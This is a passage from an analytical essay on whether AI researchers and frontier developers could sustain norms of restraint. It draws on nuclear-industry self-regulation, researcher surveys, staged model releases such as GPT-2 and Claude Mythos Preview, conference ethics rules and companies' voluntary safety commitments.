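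Safety improved greatly, with unplanned emergency shutdowns falling from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The effect of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is hard to isolate because every operator joined, which left no outsiders to compare with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, after years of visits by both INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

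The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that inspection and a credible threat matter, but the two industries differed in other ways that could explain the result. There were far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies. Most nuclear operators were regional monopolies at the time, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers.

Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete directly, and a visiting inspector from a rival would learn valuable secrets. Embedded evaluators from independent organizations avoid that problem. But the nuclear system also depends on a regulator, and no American agency licenses AI models or can close a developer as readily as the NRC can close a reactor.

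It is also unclear whether AI companies are hostages of each other. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all, which would give each a strong reason to watch the others. But customers might instead move to a rival with a better record, which would then gain from the accident. The chemical industry's polls suggest that the public blames all companies when it can't tell them apart. Clear public information about which AI companies are careful would benefit the careful ones, but it could also give them less reason to help make the others safe.

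## What surveys say researchers believe and expect of one another

A norm depends on what people expect of one another, and records of protein structures or factory emissions don't show those expectations. AI researchers have answered many survey questions about risk and about how fast their field should move, but hardly anyone has asked what they expect their colleagues and rivals to do. Better evidence on these expectations comes from other sciences.

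### Scientists' low opinion of one another

Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, analyzed survey answers from 3,247 NIH-funded American scientists in early or mid-career. About half of the mid-career scientists contacted replied, as did 43% of the early-career ones. The survey covered ideals described by the sociologist Robert Merton, such as sharing findings openly. According to BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton’s norms?*, the researchers asked scientists whether they agreed with these norms, whether they followed them, and whether other scientists did.

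Most scientists subscribed to the ideals but believed, on average, that other scientists' typical behavior went against them more than it followed them. They reported a smaller gap between the ideals and their own behavior. Competitive fields looked worse than cooperative ones, perhaps because competition tempts people to break norms or because people who have seen bad behavior are quicker to call their field competitive.

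People can fail to follow a norm that most of them privately support because they underestimate how many others support it. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers would withhold a dangerous result if they thought at least half of their colleagues would do the same. If they all guess that only 30 would, all 80 publish, and each sees the others publishing, which seems to confirm the guess. Telling them the true figure could help. But if only 30 were willing and everyone had thought 60 were, revealing the true figure would lead those 30 to publish too.

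It therefore matters whether scientists' pessimism is mistaken. Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell, because they compared what people said about themselves with what they thought of others. In a survey led from Linköping University in Sweden, with more than 11,000 responses, 44% of researchers rated themselves better than their colleagues at following good research practice and only 1% rated themselves worse, Neuroscience News reports. If scientists overrate their own conduct, their low opinion of everyone else's could be about right.

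For *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (2023), Ferguson, Littman and colleagues asked economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists whether they had ever posted data or code online, or registered a hypothesis before testing it. They also asked what share of the field did these things and what share approved of them. Of the respondents, 88% supported posting data or code and 58% supported registration, but they generally underestimated both their colleagues' support for the practices and their colleagues' use of them. The team checked respondents' reports of their own behavior against public websites and found them about 80% accurate, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the whole gap between what respondents reported doing and what they thought their colleagues did.

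Some of the gap may still come from the sample. About half of the respondents had published in top journals, and they may have been more open than the field they were describing. Beliefs may also have lagged behind a fast change in practice, since the share of established scholars who had used at least one open practice rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% in 2020. If AI researchers have recently become more willing to slow down, they could be underestimating each other's willingness for the same reason.

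### What AI researchers wanted between 2019 and 2024

Three large surveys show what AI researchers thought before 2025. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked mainly about ethics and governance. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked mainly for forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked about hopes, worries and responsibilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They first published their results in 2025.

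| Survey | When | Whom they invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | Authors of AI papers on a preprint site | 4,260 | 7.6% |

In 2019, 59% of Zhang's respondents agreed that institutions doing machine learning research should review it for possible harms before publication. Most also wanted researchers to share their methods and results, though they were less insistent about trained models. They trusted scientific and international organizations most to develop AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Chinese ones, Facebook or national militaries. This trust is related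 to Askell and colleagues' *p*, the probability that a rival will cooperate, but differs from it because someone could distrust a company's motives and still expect it to keep a particular agreement.

The share of researchers who thought society should give safety research a higher priority grew from 49% in Grace's 2016 survey to 70% in 2023. But they disagreed about speed. Asked in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current rate, 27% chose the current rate and 38% chose faster. Most researchers would lose nothing from more safety research, but they might lose something if progress slowed. Their answers about speed are therefore better evidence of whether they would have supported a norm of delay, and most did not choose slower progress.

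This was not because they thought the technology was safe. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). This need not contradict the previous finding, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and human "disempowerment" (1%) in separate categories, although Grace and colleagues had combined extinction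 and disempowerment in one of their questions. Adding all these categories to the 3% gives at most 12%, which is still a small minority.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. That is a good reason not to treat the extinction figures as measurements of the risk. The objection is weaker when the figures are used as evidence of what researchers believe, because norms depend on those beliefs whether or not they are accurate.

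The 2024 survey also found that 51% of researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who thought it was inevitable were much more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", even though they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1% of those who disagreed). They may think holding back is pointless if others will build the technology anyway. Enthusiasm for AI could also lead people to believe both that AGI is inevitable and that AI should be developed quickly, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

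### Surveys and interviews since 2025

These answers are now old. Tech Brew (2025) noted that O'Donovan's team collected its answers before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, compared with 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023. The questions differed, so the two figures don't measure how far opinion has moved, but they suggest that support for slowing down is no longer a minority view.

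A set of interviews comes closest to asking researchers what they expect of rival companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

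Field and colleagues asked interviewees what companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 with a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. But a startup founder who expected companies to release their models also cited competition, saying that laboratories "need to and want to win against each other".

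The participants were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a company crossed them. One researcher at a frontier developer thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". But almost all the participants favored more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. That could help with mistrust, because people who don't expect rivals to keep a promise have more reason to want to see what the rivals are doing.

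The interviews also suggest how researchers could misjudge each other. Those at frontier companies described regular discussions of self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. Academics described a culture in which raising the subject could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If worried academics keep quiet for this reason, their colleagues will underestimate how many people are worried. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem. Field and colleagues did not survey the participants' colleagues, so their study cannot show whether the student was right.

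There is even less evidence on what American and Chinese researchers expect of each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks and how best to address them, and predicts that the survey would find many contradictions and no clear majority. It also reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. They might say this because they would slow down if they trusted the others to do the same, as in an assurance game, or because they want to look responsible without slowing down.

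### Who answers, and whether they mean it

Most of the people invited to these surveys never replied. With a response rate of 15%, a finding that 70% of respondents want more safety research means that support among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 11% to 96%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but estimating it depends heavily on whether the people who didn't reply hold similar views to those who did. O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started it. The team used answers from 4,260 people, only 4.3% of those invited.

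Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to Grace's survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculates that the people who reply have less email or are keen to make themselves heard, and so tend to be more junior. Grace and colleagues offered payment and revealed little about the topics in advance, which should have limited how many people took part because they were worried about AI. But these steps would not have made busy senior researchers much more likely to answer.

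The surveys also reach few of the people whose restraint matters most. In O'Donovan's sample, 77% worked at universities or research organizations. Those at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), but the two groups hardly differed on several other questions. Field and colleagues found a much wider divide. This may be because O'Donovan's category covers any company that employs AI researchers, while Field's team sought out people at five frontier developers. Recruitment may also have contributed, since ten of Field's 25 participants came through professional contacts and recommendations, and seven more through papers on the subject. 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but their public commitment doesn't show what their colleagues think.

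Even an accurate survey of opinions would be an imperfect guide to conduct. Among the published social scientists in Ferguson's survey, the correlation between supporting the posting of data or code and having done it was 0.44, so differences in support accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behavior. Posting code usually takes a scientist a few hours, but an AI researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous model could lose a very well-paid job. Most researchers also don't decide when their company releases a model. AI researchers' opinions probably predict their companies' behavior less well than social scientists' opinions predict what social scientists do.

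### The question to ask

To find out whether a norm of restraint exists, someone should ask the staff and leaders of every frontier developer questions like these: "Suppose your company's next model crossed an agreed danger threshold. Would you delay it if the other leading companies would do the same? Would you delay it if they wouldn't? What share of your counterparts at those companies do you think would give each answer?"

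In Bicchieri's account, the people who matter for a norm are those who would delay only if others did. The third part of the question shows whether they expect enough others to delay, and comparing these guesses with what others actually answered shows whether they are right.

| Would delay if rivals did | Guess about rivals | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Most would too | The main conditions for a norm are in place |
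| Most | Few would | People are misjudging each other, and publishing the answers could help |
| Few | Few would | There is no norm, and companies would need different incentives |
| Few | Most would | Any restraint rests on a mistake, and publishing the answers could end it |

A full test would also measure whether respondents expect their counterparts to disapprove of a company that went ahead. Surveys of scientists' norms often leave out such expectations. *Why researchers cut corners*, for instance, measured norms by asking how researchers should ideally behave.

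Company leaders might not answer honestly. An executive who wants rivals to slow down has a reason to claim that their own company would slow down too. Anonymity would help a little, and surveyors could reward people for correctly guessing others' answers, though a small prize would mean little to people with large shareholdings.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a project proposal, describes a pledge under which individual researchers would stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough of their peers across the frontier companies signed too. Signing would be fairly safe while few others had signed, provided the organizers kept the names secret. A signature would be better evidence of willingness than a survey answer, because it could later oblige the signer to stop work.

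## Publication and conference rules in AI research

AI researchers clearly share a norm of openness, though nobody has properly measured how much restraint they expect of one another. They usually post papers online before peer review, often with the code. In 2018, thousands of them defended the norm by pledging not to write for, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that charged for access. Any rule that calls for researchers to hold something back conflicts with this norm.

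### Openness and prudence

Self-interest supports openness too. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers show their skill to peers and future employers. Companies that want to hire the best young researchers therefore have a reason to allow publication, whatever they think of its effect on the world. But in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, published as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), researchers thought their field should encourage sharing code, training data and trained models, but not require it.

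Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that a single set of principles, the Montréal Declaration of 2018, asks for both things. It says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but also that it is prudent to restrict access when misuse would probably endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that most disagreements about publication come from three kinds of belief:

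- **Risks.** Some people worry most about misuse, others about a few rich companies and countries controlling the technology.
- **Efficacy.** Withholding a result achieves little if another group will soon publish it, but even a short delay can help if defenders use the time.
- **Future needs.** If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, it is worth practicing caution on systems that may not need it.

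Researchers can also usually choose what to release, when, and to whom. Many already leave out models, data or code for practical or commercial reasons.

### How openness affects the race

If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the front. Bostrom considers a case where making a powerful system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a long lead could do the work, but in a close race it would have to let a rival overtake it. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise finds that teams of similar ability take more risks.

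Gan's model gave the opposite result because its labs publish every finding immediately, so none of them gains a lead by working faster. The developers Bostrom describes can still win by taking the last step themselves. Real companies are closer to Bostrom's case because they keep some findings private.

Bostrom's conclusions about openness depend on what developers share, and he does not recommend secrecy about everything. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they can test more directly, so outsiders may be especially good at finding safety problems. Openness also makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself.

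| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if it reveals little else that is sensitive |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it can build trust |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Algorithms and source code | Useful early on, but could tighten the race when advanced AI is near |

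Openness has fewer drawbacks early on because the information would probably spread before the critical stage anyway. A developer could therefore start open and close later. But a company that keeps the option to close can't use its present openness to convince rivals that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

### Does a publication help attackers or defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much publishing research that could be misused helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Publishing a new idea helps expert groups, publishing code helps less skilled ones, and publishing a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

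A publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, enough people work on a solution, a good solution exists, and defenders can spread it cheaply. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other flaws do not meet them. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

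Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, can't be fixed with a software patch. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. This doesn't settle whether to publish, since their comparison leaves out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress.

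They also ask researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to consider which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good way to choose a norm, but a laboratory that reasons this way may misjudge what it will achieve by following the norm alone.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold this version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment. It knew other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped few would do so at first and that the field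 would use the time to discuss publication norms.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, making larger versions available in steps and studying the effects of each.

| 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all versions; larger versions for selected partners |
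| August | 774 million | 50% | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their release. OpenAI's standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. One partner, a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, found that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies.

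By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it sometimes didn't know whom to contact at an organization or how to discuss unpublished work. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. According to OpenAI's report on the release (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company Hugging Face kept some models private, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released their fake-news generator, Grover, in stages.

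Of two students who tried to copy the full GPT-2 model, one released the result and the other, Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, did not. Leahy first planned to publish his version but changed his mind after discussing it with others. In *Addendum*, he reports that his copy was much weaker than OpenAI's, and probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, partly because somebody could have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and partly because releasing it would have undermined his argument for caution.

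Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, worked with others to release a full-size version of GPT-2. They estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They argue that if two master's students new to language modeling could do it, many others could too, and that defenders need such models to detect fake text. After their release, OpenAI's delay could no longer keep a model of this size from the public, so it was useful mainly as a trial of the release process.

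The delay also had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes how a doctor at Imperial College London adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within 24 hours, work that could have happened sooner if OpenAI had released the full model at once. Staged release also makes it harder for independent researchers to check a developer's claims, including the claim that a model is dangerous.

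Many researchers objected more to the way OpenAI announced its decision to withhold the model than to the decision itself. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, thought withholding the model achieved nothing and the announcement was a publicity stunt. The Next Web reports that journalists saw the results before publication, while one researcher complained that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. The digital rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have chosen a much better release strategy, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers need to consider how people might misuse what they release.

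### What the experiment taught

In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI mainly watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. This finding also can't show whether the delay prevented any misuse.

Readers in a Cornell study gave text from the full GPT-2 model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is risky as a general rule, because a developer could justify releasing almost any model by dividing the release into enough small steps. It would be safer to decide in advance which findings would stop the release.

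OpenAI's tool detected about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought a practical detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are artificial and the tool also wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would catch 95 artificial articles but also flag 495 genuine ones. The defensive benefit that Gokaslan and colleagues expected from releasing such models was therefore limited.

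### Claude Mythos Preview and limited access

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with more clearly dangerous abilities. It had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so that the software industry would have time to prepare. WaveSpeed lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page document about the model, its first such document for a model it was not selling.

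OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. The analogy fits Mythos Preview much better than GPT-2, because Mythos Preview's partners included companies that could fix their own software, whereas nobody could repair society's trust in written text while GPT-2 was delayed. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, giving these companies a head start is likely to help, provided they fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model.

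Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of the same class safely. It later released two versions of a successor. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to another model, while Mythos 5 lifts some safeguards for trusted partners. These stages depend on the user and the purpose, whereas the 2019 stages depended on model size.

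Limited access is now common, but usually in a weaker form, in which companies let anyone who pays use a model on their servers without giving away the model itself. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) counts OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 this way, a year after GPT-2, as the company's second break with the field's release norms. The report warns that norms restricting release may also concentrate know-how. Mythos Preview's early partners, for example, included some of the largest technology companies, whose smaller competitors may have had to wait for access.

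Restricting a model to chosen partners is a bigger step, and one company doing it does not establish a norm. Other developers still publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that these developers also release models in tiers, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment. This matters more for open-weight models than for paid services, because a developer can withdraw a service but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

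### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

Conferences can influence researchers because researchers need published papers to get jobs and grants. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The statement had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, though researchers submitting theoretical work could simply say that they foresaw none. The conference did not allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because of its statement.

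NeurIPS also asked ethics advisers to examine papers that raised concerns. Of roughly 9,500 submissions that year, it rejected four on ethical grounds, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Ethics review could therefore block a paper, but it directly affected very few authors.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, coded a sample of the 2020 statements by theme. The statements covered topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied in how specific and certain they were. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all of that year's papers and examined whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. They concluded that such requirements need better incentives, clearer guidance and more open deliberation.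 Neither study could show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research, because both analyzed what authors wrote after doing the work.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact. By 2025, it rejected papers submitted without the checklist before review. Authors had to state whether they had discussed positive and negative effects on society and answer a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason, so the conference could make them consider a risk without making them reduce it.

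### Review before funding at Stanford

Stanford University tried asking about risks earlier, at the funding stage. Its Ethics and Society Review covers dangers to society, which ordinary ethics boards usually leave out because they focus on experiment participants. Applicants to participating grant programs describe their project's risks and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines comments and may ask for changes. Researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process.

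*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi et al., 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant program. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again.

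This is more encouraging than the evidence from NeurIPS, but it comes from a small group. The margin of error on the 58% runs from 37% to 77%, which implies that only about 26 people answered. The researchers were also judging their own projects, and the team that ran the review conducted the survey. A comparison with similar projects that did not go through the review would show more clearly whether the review made research safer.

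### What the Partnership on AI recommended

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, drew on the experience of GPT-2 and NeurIPS for *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what is new in their work and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power they used.
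- They should discuss consequences routinely with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review risks from the earliest stage of a project.
- They should praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences of their work.
- They should use a separate process, with a wider range of experts, to decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full.

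The last two recommendations belong together because authors would learn to hide risks if a conference rejected papers for the risks they described. Partnership on AI therefore wants reviewers to reward frank discussion of risks, and the experts who judge the danger to look beyond what the authors disclose. These experts could suggest removing details, releasing the work in stages or restricting the code, much as the biosecurity board first suggested for the influenza papers.

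Reporting the computing power used in a project helps other scientists repeat the work and indicates who could afford to copy it. With such a figure, OpenAI's critics and defenders could have estimated early on how long a delay was likely to last.

### Do the rules only produce paperwork?

Partnership on AI itself warns that researchers may treat badly designed rules as a box-ticking exercise and come to resent them. Completing a form can also make people think they have dealt with a risk when they have missed it.

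The International Conference on Machine Learning, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024 but offers authors a stock text for cases where they see nothing unusual to discuss. The text says that the work could have many consequences for society and that none needs highlighting. Authors can comply with the rule by pasting it in, without having to think about their own work. This saves time on a purely mathematical paper, but it also lets authors avoid the question when their work deserves more thought.

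The objection is strong against statements that authors write just before a deadline. By then they have finished the research, and often they can change only the wording or what they release. As with trial registration in medicine, it is easier to check that authors have filled in a form than that they have taken it seriously.

The objection is weaker against Stanford's review, because applicants can still change their plans and must answer a panel's questions. But such reviews take experts' time, and a conference could not easily review thousands of submissions this way. Partnership on AI suggests short statements for minor advances and longer ones for major advances. A conference could also have experts examine a random sample of ordinary papers, so that authors would know someone might read what they wrote.

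### Do the rules bind only universities?

A more serious objection is that conferences can't control work that nobody submits to them. Companies build nearly all the leading models and can announce and sell them without conference review. The rules would therefore mostly burden academics, who need publications more and usually work with less powerful models.

The rules do affect company researchers who still want to publish for the reputational reasons Bostrom describes. University research also matters because companies and attackers can both build on published ideas. But conferences have the least influence over the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

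Companies can also present commercial secrecy as caution. Partnership on AI notes that outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart. One clue is whether the company gives up revenue by restricting a model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 for free after nine months, which suggests that profit was not its main reason for the delay. It sold access to GPT-3, so it had both cautious and commercial reasons to keep that model private. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, which is some evidence of caution, although the restriction also advertised how powerful the model was.

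Whittlestone and Ovadya think that established procedures for publication decisions would make it harder to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding work. Conferences could require every author to state what they have withheld and whether they did so for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both. Reviewers could rarely check these statements, but company researchers might hesitate to sign a false one when their colleagues know the truth.

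## Safety promises and shared safety work among rival AI companies

Conferences have little influence over the companies that build the leading models, but those companies have made their own safety promises. The most demanding was OpenAI's 2018 pledge to help a careful rival.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without enough time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be the rival having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

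OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, whose estimate of the rival's chances would count, or whether "assisting" meant lending staff and computing power or just giving advice. A company losing a race has good reason to judge the leader too careless to deserve help, or not quite close enough to success. The trigger also works badly in a close race, because two companies could each have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years and each expect to get there first. In the same charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have enough influence, so it was promising both to stay in front and to give way to a careful rival that got ahead.

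OpenAI has never announced that it was using the clause, but its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The nearest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about merging the two companies. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports testimony that Anthropic was excited at first. But Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that the board wanted Amodei to replace Altman and that the idea did not get far. The board was looking for a chief executive rather than stepping aside for a rival that was close to AGI.

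The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Unlike the old clause, this could apply even when OpenAI is ahead, but Altman specifies no trigger and does not promise that OpenAI will stop competing. He also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI changes its principles, but he does not mention or explain the omission of the old clause.

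That October, Altman told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American news report. He preferred an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. He also raised the possibility of merging the leading laboratories, which would come closer to the old promise. OpenAI had much less to lose by stepping aside in 2018, when it was a young nonprofit without a large business to protect.

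### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publicly report what their models could and couldn't do.

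Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

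The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The members were also the largest model developers, so the gap doesn't show that membership makes a company more careful. Some promises made little sense for the other signatories, several of which mostly did not build models.

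Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which can't be right if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so neither the researchers nor anyone else could tell whether a company was keeping its security private or neglecting it. The White House accord of September 2026 at least adds audits.

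Companies made a stronger promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty of them agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one. This is a discouraging start, because publishing a document is far easier than halting a model, and anyone can check whether a company has done it.

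### What the safety frameworks require

A safety framework requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. For example, a company might decide that if its tests show a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, it must put particular defenses against theft and misuse in place before releasing the model, and should stop if it can't.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

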